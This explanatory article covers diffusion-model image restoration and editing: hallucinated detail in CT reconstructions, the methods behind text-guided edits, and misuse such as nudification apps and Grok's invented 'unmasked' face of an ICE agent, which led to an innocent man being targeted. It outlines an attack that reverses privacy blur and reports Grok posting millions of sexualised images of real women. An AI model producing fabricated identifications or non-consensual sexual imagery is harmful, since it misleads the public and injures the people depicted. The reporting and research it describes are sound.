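A posterior sample is white 70% of the time and black 30% of the time, so it always looks real. It differs from the true pixel in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, each with a squared error of 4, so its expected squared error is 1.68, exactly twice that of the average. This factor of two holds for an exact posterior sample of any image and lowers PSNR by about 3 dB.

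The algorithm could also choose white every time, since white is more probable. Its expected error would be 1.2. Each result would look real on its own, but a large collection of them would not, because 30% of the pixels should be black and none would be.

Researchers call this conflict the perception–distortion trade-off. Distortion is the average difference from the true image, which PSNR measures. Perception here means how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images. One compromise is to go halfway from the average to a random sample, which gives either 0.7 or −0.3, with an expected error of 1.05. None of these choices adds any information about the pixel.

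Someone who sees one sharp result can't tell that there was a 30% chance of the opposite answer. Running the sampler again helps, but even with an exact sampler, five runs all agree about 17% of the time.

### Walnuts in a CT scanner

A CT scanner sends X-rays through an object from many directions, and each reading measures the total density along one line. Denker and colleagues used simulated scans of walnuts because they could control how much information was missing by changing the number of angles. They used 16, 32, 64 and 128 evenly spaced angles, plus 8 for an additional illustration.

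The comparison covered diffusion solvers and learned regularizers, which are trained versions of the older penalty R(x). A small regularizer, WCRR, has about 10,000 adjustable parameters. A larger one, LSR, has 4 million and penalises an image according to how much a denoising network would change it. The diffusion models have about 80 million. The comparison also included PnP-Flow, which uses a flow model, a type of model closely related to diffusion models.

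To check data consistency, they divided each reconstruction's squared misfit by the squared misfit expected from the true image. A score of 1 means the reconstruction fits the measurements as well as the true image does, and a score far above 1 means it contradicts them.

With 16 angles, LSR had a PSNR of 29.60 dB, against 27.71 for DiffPIR and 27.56 for PnP-Flow. Yet DiffPIR scored 0.63 for data consistency and PnP-Flow 0.72, so neither method's reconstructions contradicted the measurements. Denker and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to hallucinations, meaning realistic details that the measurements do not support. In their 8-angle illustration, the generative methods drew crisp structures inside the walnut that had nothing in common with the real ones, while the regularizers produced a blur. Comparing the reconstruction with the measurements would not have exposed the invented structures,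 because many different walnuts could produce the same measurements from eight angles.

DPS did worse, at 22.84 dB, and its data consistency score of 3.66 shows that it failed to fit even the measurements it had. Another test suggests that the solver was at fault. With 128 angles, the measurements nearly determine the image, so a good method should approach the true image as the noise disappears. When Denker and colleagues reduced the noise from 0.005 to zero, LSR improved from 36.02 to 45.76 dB and PnP-Flow from 36.22 to 45.37, but DPS stayed at about 27 dB. A poor solver can therefore produce false detail even when the problem has a single good answer.

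In the next experiment, Denker and colleagues retrained every method on CT scans of human organs, synthetic pictures of ellipses, or celebrity faces, then used it to reconstruct walnuts again. The table gives PSNR in dB for 32 angles.

| Method | Trained on walnuts | Human CT scans | Ellipses | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCRR | 29.07 | 28.27 | 27.44 | 26.47 |
| LSR | 31.86 | 26.61 | 25.17 | 29.37 |
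| DiffPIR | 30.90 | 21.44 | 24.70 | 27.57 |
| DPS | 25.75 | 19.38 | 23.86 | 24.01 |
| PnP-Flow | 31.24 | 22.38 | 24.08 | 24.09 |

The smallest model lost the least, at most 2.6 dB. DiffPIR lost more than 9 dB when its training images came from human patients, so its squared error grew about ninefold. Its data consistency score was then 0.35, so this very inaccurate picture fitted the readings better than the true walnut did, presumably by reproducing some of the noise. Oddly, training on celebrity faces gave better walnut reconstructions than training on real CT scans of people. Denker and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3.0, a much larger, general-purpose text-to-image model. Guided by a description of a walnut scan, it reached 26.78 dB, below DiffPIR trained on faces.

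The same weakness is easier to see in photographs. Denker and colleagues used DiffPIR, with a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces, to fill a large hole in a picture of a cat. The filled area included part of a human face. WCRR and LSR filled the hole with a smooth smear, which was also wrong, but obviously so. Denker and colleagues prefer the smear for scientific and medical images because a doctor can see that the method has failed.

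Their results don't favour regularizers everywhere, however. When the actual scanning angles differed slightly from those in the forward operator, PnP-Flow did better than LSR, scoring 28.96 dB against 28.62 at 32 angles. In fourfold enlargement of celebrity faces, with a prior trained on such faces, DiffPIR beat WCRR on both PSNR (26.86 against 25.29) and LPIPS (0.106 against 0.486). A generative prior is the right tool for making a hole in a holiday photograph look natural, where a smear is useless, but the filling becomes dangerous when someone treats it as a record of what was there.

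### Blurred and pixelated faces

People often blur or pixelate a face or number plate to hide it. The two methods look about equally effective, but they create different types of inverse problem.

Removing a blur is an ill-conditioned problem, but an attacker may still be able to recover what it hid. Strong pixelation, by contrast, divides the region into a few large blocks and keeps only the average colour of each. A face reduced to a 4 × 4 grid has only 16 values left per colour channel, and a huge number of different faces could produce the same values.

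Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, tested this on software that people use, which rounds pixel values and takes other shortcuts. Their attack starts with random noise as its first guess. It blurs the guess with a copy of the same software, measures the difference from the published picture, and adjusts the guess to reduce that difference, repeating these steps 5,000 times. The method needs no diffusion model and no knowledge of what faces look like.

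For ethical reasons, they measured success on digits and licence plates instead of real people's faces. They ran a recognition program on each picture before and after the attack, and the table shows the percentage of characters it read correctly.

| Method of hiding | Licence plates | House numbers | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 35 → 88 | 56.8 → 84.2 | 47.8 → 79.8 |
| Heavier blur | 26 → 60 | 29.6 → 55.4 | 12.9 → 58.8 |
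| 4 × 4 pixelation | 24.6 → 24.6 | 25.9 → 25.9 | 23.5 → 23.4 |

The attack recovered much of what the blur had hidden but gained nothing against pixelation. Pixelating an already pixelated picture leaves it unchanged, so the blocky picture fits the data perfectly and the attack has no basis for choosing the original over it. Mahloujifar and colleagues also show examples of faces recovered from blur but give no success rate for them. Their attacker knows the exact software, the settings and the outline of the blurred area. An attacker with a photograph from an unknown source would have to guess these, so the figures are close to the worst case.

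Pixelation hides less when there are only a few possible answers. In another test, Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of pixelated digits. It identified 84% of handwritten digits from a 4 × 4 grid, and 55% of the more varied digits from house numbers. Sixteen block averages are often enough to choose among ten digits, but not to pick out one face among millions. A diffusion solver could still produce a sharp face that matches all sixteen averages exactly, but it would almost certainly not be the face of the person in the original photo.

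### The "unmasking" in Minneapolis

In January 2026, users of the social network X tried to recover a face hidden behind a cloth mask. A mask hides part of a face as completely as a hole in the photograph would.

On 7 January, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Nicole Good, a 37-year-old American, in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but a mask covered the agent's face. Tuquero (2026) reports in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that people on X uploaded images of the agent to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and asked it to remove the mask. Grok produced pictures of a bare-faced man in the same tactical gear.

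Several versions spread. In some, the man was smiling, although the video had never shown his mouth. In *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, Duke (2026) traced the pose in one picture to news footage of the masked agent standing in the same place and making the same pointing gesture. One user said in a caption that Grok had made the image, but others presented the face as real. One on X asked whether anyone had seen the man, and one on Facebook told readers to call the Minneapolis police.

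The name Steve Grove soon circulated with the pictures, though nobody has established where it came from. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota and did not work for ICE. Tuquero notes that Grove resembles the man in the generated pictures. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), Grove woke to find his Facebook page under attack. Meta then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. People also turned their anger on another Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. The newspaper had to announce that the agent had no known affiliation with it and that it believed a "coordinated online disinformation campaign" was under way.

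The *Star Tribune*, NPR and other outlets used records, not the generated face, to identify the agent as Jonathan Ross. Officials had said that the agent had been dragged by a car the previous June, and a federal court filing about such an incident named Ross.

The uncovered part of the agent's face contained some information. Suppose it would have fitted one man in 10,000. The United States has roughly 130 million adult men, so about 13,000 would match. Even a perfect image model could only draw one plausible face from the range those men represent, and that face might not closely match any of them. Improving a model would make the face more convincing but would not reduce the number of possible matches. Anyone who searched for a man who looked like the picture had a good chance of finding one. Hany Farid, a specialist in image analysis at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR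 that such an enhanced image may be "visually clear" but "devoid of reality" when used to identify someone.

These pictures may not have come from a diffusion model. xAI described Aurora, the image model it introduced for Grok in December 2024, as autoregressive, meaning it predicts a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise from the whole image. The coverage of the Minneapolis case does not identify the model that handled the requests. The same limit applies whichever model it was, because the mask hid the nose, mouth and jaw, and any model or sketch artist would have to guess them.

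### Police photographs

Police staff have also published pictures with invented details, apparently without meaning to mislead anyone. In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a photograph of a recovered bass guitar, described as a Fender worth NZ$4,299. Commenters pointed out that the bass in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and one valued it at $600. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), which draws on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, explains that the instrument was a Fender, but a staff member had used AI to improve the focus because it looked "too blurry" in the original photograph. If the lettering was too blurred to read, both brand names were plausible, and the software supplied the wrong one. Police deleted the post and said that the edit had broken their own rules.

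The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025) reports that an officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs. ChatGPT added the badge but also changed the evidence, although the officer was not trying to reconstruct anything. According to Police1, English text on the packaging became gibberish, and some items were partly hidden or had disappeared. When members of the public complained, senior officers at first assumed that the real packaging had gibberish on it. An inpainting tool that pasted the original pixels back outside the badge would have prevented these changes, but a user can't tell from the finished picture whether a tool has done so.

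In June 2026, Vancouver police used software to remove the names of accused people from a photograph of seized drugs and cash. Their post of the edited image carried a "made with AI" label and drew complaints. In CTV News' *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash*, a spokesperson says the department replaced the image with the original photograph, cropped to exclude the names. Cropping hid the names just as well without adding anything to the picture.

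### Enhanced video in court

In 2024 a judge in Washington State had to decide whether a jury should see AI-enhanced video. The defendant in *State of Washington v. Puloka* faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting and, according to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, claimed self-defence. A bystander had filmed ten seconds of the shooting on a phone. That recording was already in evidence, but the defence also wanted to show a version that its expert had sharpened and enlarged with Topaz Labs software.

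The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, objected that the new version had sixteen times as many pixels as the original. This corresponds to a fourfold enlargement in each direction, which Denker and colleagues class as non-identifiable for faces. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* lists his other complaints, including that the software had altered shapes and colours and added information that was not in the original files.

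Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts apply the *Frye* standard, which requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted among the relevant specialists. He decided that those specialists were forensic video analysts, and found that they had not reviewed or accepted the software and could not reproduce its results. The defence's own expert did not know what videos the model had learned from, or whether it used generative AI. The judge also found that the software used opaque methods to show what the model "thinks should be shown", as quoted in ZDNET's *a US judge bars using AI-enhanced video in a murder trial*, and that arguing about it could take up a trial of its own. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reported that both sides were to use the original recording instead.

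Much of this reasoning concerns secrecy and lack of testing, which developers could fix. In *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, Newman (2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expected that courts might eventually accept similar technology. That seems reasonable for some uses, such as removing a known blur. Analysts could publish their method, test it on footage of the same quality and tell the jury its error rate. Enlargement is harder to justify, because even a thoroughly tested model would have to guess any detail too small for the phone to record.

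## How does the same method alter a photograph?

Suppose a photograph shows a street sign that reads MILL LANE. Repairing a scratch across the sign and rewriting it as HILL LANE are almost the same calculation. Both sample from

p(x | y, c) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x | c)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", y stands for the measurements, and c is a written description of the wanted picture. A restorer can leave c empty, which gives the ordinary posterior. An editor can change the mask inside the forward operator, the description, or how strictly the result must fit the photograph. A developer can also train a network to produce the edited picture directly.

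### Choosing the mask

An editor chooses which pixels to replace by drawing a mask over the M. The software treats those pixels as missing, even though the file still contains them. The formula doesn't depend on why a pixel is missing, so RePaint or DPS would fill this hole just as it would fill a scratch in a damaged photograph. Daras and colleagues list removing and replacing objects among the normal uses of inpainting.

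A mask alone is often enough to delete something from a photograph. If the mask covers a whole sign on a wall, the model may fill the area with more wall. Changing the sign to show a particular word takes more control, because a model given no text description might well restore the original letters.

### Adding a description

Suppose that only M and H fit the gap, and that one pixel inside it is white (+1) for an M and black (−1) for an H. From the rest of the picture, the model gives +1 a probability of 0.7 and −1 a probability of 0.3. The user then asks for a sign that reads HILL LANE, and this description is 20 times likelier to accompany a picture with −1 than one with +1. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities by these weights:

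+1: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

−1: 0.3 × 20 = 6

Dividing by the total, 6.7, gives −1 a probability of about 0.90. The description has tilted the prior towards the false letter.

As with the dog's eye colour, the misfit to the known pixels is zero either way, so the likelihood cancels out. A data consistency test therefore can't reveal the alteration, since it compares only the pixels outside the mask, which nobody changed. Someone who sees only the published picture can't even run the test, because the file doesn't show where the mask was.

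Samplers usually strengthen the tilt through classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with and without the description, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

noise used = noise without text + ω · (noise with text − noise without text)

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary prediction for that description. A higher value acts roughly as if the description counted ω times. At ω = 2, the factor of 20 becomes 400 and the probability of −1 rises to 0.994. *Regularization by Texts for Latent Diffusion Inverse Solvers* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used ω = 7.5 in its main experiments.

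Their solver, TReg, combines a description with a forward operator. It works on compressed codes. At regular intervals it denoises the code using the description, decodes the estimate, adjusts the pixels to fit the measurements and encodes the result again. It then mixes the two codes:

new code = ᾱₜ₋₁ · (code fitted to the measurements) + (1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · (code from the description)

Early in the run, ᾱ is close to 0, so the description sets the broad layout. As ᾱ approaches 1 near the end, the measurements correct the details. The user controls the description and the guidance strength, while the solver preserves whatever the forward operator measured.

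Kim and colleagues took 250 pictures of fried rice, shrank them by a factor of 16 in each direction and told TReg that they showed spaghetti. TReg produced spaghetti with a mean squared misfit to the small pictures of 0.005. An earlier latent solver, PSLD, had a misfit of 0.020 and matched the word "spaghetti" less closely. In an inpainting test, they covered a square in photographs of cats and asked for a dog, and TReg filled the gap to match. The false description still has to be compatible with the measurements, and Kim and colleagues note that describing a blurred baby as a dog doesn't work well.

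A text description also makes repeated runs agree. Kim and colleagues reconstructed one blurred picture ten times. Without text, the results included scenes as different as a car and a bedroom, but adding text made them consistent apart from details such as the position of the head. Someone who uses agreement between runs as a sign of certainty would be misled here, because the extra agreement came from the user's words.

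Some solvers estimate the description from the data instead. *Prompt-Tuning Latent Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (Chung, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduced P2L, which repeatedly adjusts the text's numerical code so that the reconstruction fits the measurements better. *LATINO-PRO* (Spagnoletti, Prost and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the description from the measurements, but uses a faster type of image generator. These methods give the user little control over the content, which suits restoration. Kim and colleagues found that P2L took two minutes to restore a blurred picture and TReg took about 16 seconds.

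### Loosening the fit to the photograph

With an exact mask, nothing outside the hole changes. Other editors let the whole picture change but keep it close to the original. The simplest is *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021), in which the user paints rough strokes on a picture, such as a crude H over the M. The software adds noise up to a chosen level, t₀, and then runs the usual denoising process from there. The noise hides the brush marks, and denoising replaces them with something more like real lettering.

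The formula also describes SDEdit, even though it needs no forward operator. The noisy copy of the picture acts as y, because denoising it samples from the clean images that could have produced it with added noise. The user adds this noise deliberately to weaken the data term.

Suppose a text-guided version starts from the unpainted sign, and the description favours −1 over +1 by 6 to 0.7, as before. The photograph records +1, and the noisy copy also reads +1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a true value of +1 is about 3,000 times likelier than −1 to give that reading, so the false value, −1, has a probability of 0.3%. If the standard deviation is 2, the factor falls to 1.65 and the probability of −1 rises to 84%. A whole letter takes more noise to erase than one pixel does, because hundreds of pixels contain evidence of the M.

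Large areas survive the noise better than small details. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 changes the average of 10,000 pixels of brick wall by only about 0.02, so the wall keeps its colour while individual bricks may come back different. The user controls the strokes and the noise level, t₀. Meng and colleagues found that t₀ between 0.3 and 0.6 works well for reasonable inputs, on a scale where 0 returns the input and 1 gives an unrelated image. SDEdit preserves only the broad layout unless the user adds a mask to protect particular areas.

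#### Inversion to noise

SDEdit's random noise destroys detail that the user might want to keep. Inversion instead looks for the noise that the model would have turned into the photograph. The model then generates a new picture from that noise, using a different description.

Some samplers add no fresh noise, so their steps can in principle be reversed to turn a photograph into noise. The software predicts the noise in the photograph, adds it instead of subtracting it, and repeats this until the picture looks like noise (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024, *There and Back Again*). Reversing a step exactly would require the network's prediction for the next, noisier picture, which doesn't exist yet. The software uses the prediction for the current picture instead, which introduces a small error at every step.

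Staniszewski and colleagues found that the errors are largest in smooth areas such as sky, and that most of the error there arises in the first tenth of the steps. The recovered noise varies too little in these areas, which weakens edits to them. A flat painted sign is one such area. To correct this, they replace the first inversion steps with ordinary random noise.

Better inversion doesn't solve the whole problem. *FlowEdit* (Kulikov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2024) points out that edits often lose the original's structure even when the original is a generated picture whose starting noise is known exactly. The user of an inversion editor controls the old and new descriptions, but can't ensure that the same noise will lead to the same street.

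*FlowOpt* (Ronai, Kulikov and Michaeli, 2025) compares the finished picture directly with the photograph. The method generates a picture from the new description, subtracts the photograph, changes the starting noise by a small fraction of the difference, and repeats. For FLUX, a widely used text-to-image model, the fraction is 0.0025. If the search converged completely, it would reproduce the original photograph without the requested change. The user therefore picks an intermediate picture that matches the new description and still resembles the photograph.

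Signals other than text can also steer the edit. *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control* (Chang, Kim and Ye, 2025) uses any function that scores images and has a usable derivative, such as a measure of style. The method adjusts the whole path from noise to image to raise the score, and penalizes large adjustments to keep the result close to the original.

#### FlowEdit

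FlowEdit, a method by Kulikov and colleagues, skips inversion. It uses a flow model, which represents a noisy picture as (1 − t) · image + t · noise and predicts a velocity equal to the noise minus the image. FlowEdit starts with the photograph itself and repeats four operations as t decreases.

1. Add random noise to the photograph.
2. Work out how much this changed each pixel, and add the same change to the current edited version.
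3. Predict a velocity for the first picture using the old description, and for the second using the new one.
4. Subtract the first velocity from the second, and move the edited version by the difference times the step size.

Suppose the noise at a pixel on the wall is 1.2, and the model predicts a clean value of 0.4 under either description. Both velocities are 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so their difference is zero and the pixel stays the same. At a pixel in the letter with the same noise, the model predicts +1 with the old description and −1 with the new one. The velocities are 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and 1.2 − (−1) = 2.2, which differ by 2. As t falls from 1 to 0, this difference moves the pixel by −2, from +1 to −1.

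Real predictions are vaguer, especially at high noise, so the edit begins with coarse structure and ends with texture. Skipping some of the early steps gives a weaker edit that stays closer to the photograph. The user chooses how many steps to skip and provides the two descriptions. The rest of the photograph stays the same only if the two predictions agree there, and the method has no mask to ensure that they do.

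### Training a network for the task

The methods so far reuse a general image generator. A model trained specifically for inpainting instead receives the mask and the unmasked pixels as additional inputs, and learns to fill holes with content that matches both the surroundings and a caption. Because the mask is an input, a single network can handle holes of any shape.

*InverFill* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to build such a tool. A developer can retrain the whole network, or freeze it and train a smaller branch beside it, as in BrushNet. Blended sampling needs no training and works much like RePaint, but it operates on compressed codes and uses a written description.

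In all of these tools, the user controls the mask and the text. The software can preserve everything outside the mask exactly by pasting the original pixels back at the end, but the new content inside the mask has to match the pixels at the edge. Vu and colleagues found that blended sampling matches them poorly with fast models, which generate a picture in about four steps. Each step makes a large change, which leaves little opportunity to correct unsuitable starting noise. InverFill trains a second network to produce starting noise that fits the visible part of the photograph. This adds as little as 0.06 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

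With an instruction-based editor, the user uploads a photograph and writes what to change, without supplying a mask or a pair of descriptions. Tim Brooks, Aleksander Holynski and Alexei Efros published an early example, InstructPix2Pix, in 2023. They used a language model to write editing instructions and an image generator to make matching "before" and "after" pictures for each edit. They then trained a diffusion model to produce the "after" picture from the "before" picture and the instruction.

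In terms of the formula, the network learns the distribution of edited pictures given both inputs, without a separate data term. InstructPix2Pix gives the user two strength settings, one for staying close to the original and one for following the instruction. It preserves unrelated parts of the picture only because the training pairs mostly did, so no particular pixel is guaranteed to stay the same. The garbled packaging in the drug photograph from Maine shows how such an edit can go wrong.

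### Unwanted changes, speed and lighting

Whole-image editing often alters things the user wanted to keep. *SAM-Flow* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that FlowEdit and inversion methods update the entire compressed code, so the new description can affect any part of the picture. The paper lists drifting backgrounds, textures that leak out of the target area, distorted layouts and people who come out looking like someone else.

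SAM-Flow builds a mask automatically. It first makes a rough edit, which it uses only to find where the new object is likely to go. It then finds the areas that the network associates with the relevant words in both the original and the rough edit, and combines these areas. FlowEdit's update applies inside the combined area and in a soft border around it, while the rest returns to the original code at each step. Finding the area takes at least one additional edit.

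Other recent work has mainly made editing faster. *One Evaluation Is Enough* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the FlowEdit idea to a single update. Its method, ECT, adds noise once, estimates the clean picture under the old and new descriptions, and adds about two thirds of the difference to the original code. An optional refinement pass adds a little noise and then removes it.

The table compares ECT with other editors on SNR-Bench, a set of 80 edits. It gives background PSNR (higher means fewer unwanted changes), the average of three scores out of 5 from an AI judge, and the time per picture. FlowEdit and the related method DRFS ran on Stable Diffusion 3.5, while ChordEdit and ECT ran on the faster SD-Turbo.

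| Editor | Background PSNR (dB) | Judge's average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowEdit, many steps | 19.26 | 4.49 | 3.1 |
| DRFS, many steps | 20.05 | 4.56 | 5.4 |
| InfEdit, four steps | 20.87 | 4.34 | 0.43 |
| ChordEdit, one update | 18.95 | 3.64 | 0.27 |
| ECT, one update | 20.91 | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| ECT with refinement | 19.02 | 4.36 | 0.26 |

Without refinement, ECT preserves the background better than FlowEdit but gets a much lower score from the judge. An editor that did nothing would preserve the background perfectly, so background preservation means little without the judge's score. With refinement, ECT comes close to FlowEdit on both measures, and its main advantage on this test is speed, since it takes about a twelfth of the time.

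A larger test, PIE-Bench, shows a clearer improvement. It has 700 edits, 556 of them with usable background markings. FlowEdit scored 19.17 dB in 4.0 seconds, and ECT with refinement scored 23.74 dB in 0.21 seconds. The typical background error per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), fell from about 0.12 to 0.08, which is still far from an unchanged background.

A face can also change into a different person's with little effect on averages like these. If a face fills 1% of the background and its pixels are wrong by 0.3, it adds only 0.0009 to the mean squared error, compared with a total of about 0.006 for ECT with refinement.

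A manual mask avoids changes to the background, but it can make lighting errors worse. A diffusion model has no explicit representation of the sun or the camera, so it gets shadows and perspective right only as far as it has learned these patterns from photographs. When it replaces one letter on a sign, the neighbouring letters provide the slant, typeface and direction of the light. Adding a person to the street is harder, because the person's shadow may need to fall on pavement outside the mask, where the software can't draw it. A whole-image editor can draw the shadow, but a background measure like the one above would count the correctly darkened pixels as an error.

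## How are these tools misused, and on what scale?

The best-documented misuse is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude pictures of a real person made or shared without their consent. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) traces the "undress" function of nudification apps to ordinary inpainting, the technique that Photoshop offers as "generative fill". The inpainting model keeps the face and surroundings and draws a new body. An older technique, the face swap, puts the victim's face on another person's body. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two do similar harm even though they change opposite parts of the picture.

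Neither technique recovers anything about the victim, because clothes hide a body as completely as the cloth mask hid the agent's jaw in Minneapolis. The model has to generate a fictional body, but the face is real and people recognise it.

The pictures can do harm whether or not they are accurate. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites research that found psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm to victims, some of whom withdraw from online life for fear of harassment. Daffalla and colleagues list trauma, anxiety and stigma, and describe abusers using the pictures for bullying, for extortion and against their partners. A believable threat to make a picture may be enough for extortion.

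Schools are a common setting for misuse. Daffalla and colleagues cite a count by *Wired* and Indicator of publicly reported incidents since 2023, which covers 90 schools and more than 600 students. Surveys suggest that many more cases go unreported. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites one survey in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" such an image. The British figure may include teenagers who only saw an image of someone else.

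### Apps on ordinary phones

Apple and Google prohibit apps for undressing people, so Daffalla and colleagues tested face-swap apps, which have a more innocent purpose. They searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps, 210 from each. They excluded 265, mostly because the app had no face swap, allowed swaps only into the developer's own scenes, was no longer in the store or didn't work. In each of the remaining 155, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body. They used four pairs of AI-generated pictures, showing a light-skinned man and woman and a dark-skinned man and woman.

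All four swaps worked in 109 apps (70%), while 16 apps blocked some of them and 30 blocked all four. Every swap worked in 80% of the apps from Apple's store and 59% of those from Google's. Of the 16 inconsistent apps, eight let through only pictures of people with dark skin, and three let through only pictures of people with light skin. This suggests that some nudity filters work less well on dark skin, although 16 apps is a small sample. Some apps warned users not to upload explicit pictures but still completed the swap. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones, and none of the store descriptions mentioned nudity.

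These results show what the apps allow but don't measure how often people use them for abuse. The researchers used the apps' ordinary buttons and menus and saw only the finished pictures, so they couldn't tell whether a diffusion model made the swap.

A much larger figure, 5.5 billion downloads, comes from Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026). The watchdog group found 135 different apps that could sexualise a photograph, and took their combined download count from AppMagic, an analytics firm. To find the apps, it created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. It tried 14 search terms, some of which the stores blocked, and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned, using pictures of AI-generated women.

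That total covers every download of the 135 apps, so it doesn't measure use of their sexual features, as Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026) notes. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) adds that the list includes apps that could put someone in a bikini or lingerie, and that the group didn't specify how many could produce full nudity. Apple objected to the label "nudify" for some of the apps, which it described as conventional photo and video editors.

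The group's earlier totals were far smaller. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's, with 705 million downloads in total. Its April investigation counted 483 million downloads, according to International Business Times UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. October's total is eleven times April's, but the two don't measure the same thing. April's seven search terms all concerned nudity, deepfakes or face swaps, while October's list added general ones such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator". These broader searches can bring up mainstream editors, and a single popular editor can add hundreds of millions of downloads.

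Parental controls made no useful difference on Google's store, where supervised accounts reached 51 apps and unsupervised ones reached 47. On Apple's store, supervised accounts reached 24 apps, compared with 61 for unsupervised ones. These results don't depend on the download figures. The investigators played the part of the parents and approved the downloads, but only for apps that the store had rated as suitable for a 13-year-old. Developers supply the information behind those ratings, and some of the apps were rated for children as young as four.

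Searching the stores can also miss apps that look harmless there and reveal a deepfake tool after installation. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers found such apps in a network of more than 400 apps and websites.

### Free editors on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open AI models. It also hosts 1.5 million Spaces, web pages where anyone can run a model without installing it. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited Spaces in three stages for the research group AI Forensics.

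Researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking their output for explicit content, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. Reading the code can't reveal every safeguard, because the underlying model may block some requests itself.

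In the second stage, the researchers gave an AI-generated picture of a person to each of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces and asked it to undress the person. Seven of the nine did so. The researchers used plain, undisguised requests, so a user would need no technical skill to get the same result.

Finally, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but always returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week, these decoys collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted them, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand. The model classed about 790 (73%) as sexual. Of these, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests.

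The audit also found that 6.7% of the sexual requests, roughly 50 in the week, concerned a minor. These requests made up about 4.9% of all submissions. In a later note, the group gives "up to 4.5%" without explaining the difference.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise the decoys as sexual tools. It might equally be too high for image editing in general, since people whose requests mainstream editors have refused have more reason to try unfamiliar free ones than people who want to remove a background, which almost any editor can do. The figure measures demand at a few new, apparently unmoderated Spaces. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

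AI Forensics' project web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), has a 5 August update about an automatic test for Spaces that can undress people. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) explain in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that checking for nudity alone isn't enough, because some people make sexual pictures with consent or of nobody real. Their test also compares the faces before and after the edit to check that the person is still identifiable. They argue that Spaces aren't too varied to test, since 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces use the same software framework, which lets another program send them pictures. The test found "multiple" Spaces that could undress people, but the note gives no number or estimate of how common they are.

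The audit doesn't name the nine models or give their type. The few Spaces that did check their output typically used a filter supplied with Stable Diffusion. This suggests that some of them run diffusion models, but it doesn't show whether the seven models that complied are diffusion models.

### Grok in January 2026

Most of the tools described so far work in private, but Grok, the chatbot that also produced the false faces in the Minneapolis case, posted its pictures from a public account on X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to change her clothes, and the result would appear under her post. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted about 312,000 images in the previous nine days, and from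 31 December to 8 January it posted over 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

Three organisations examined large samples of them. The AI Forensics figures come from Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*.

| Organisation | Images examined | Dates | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
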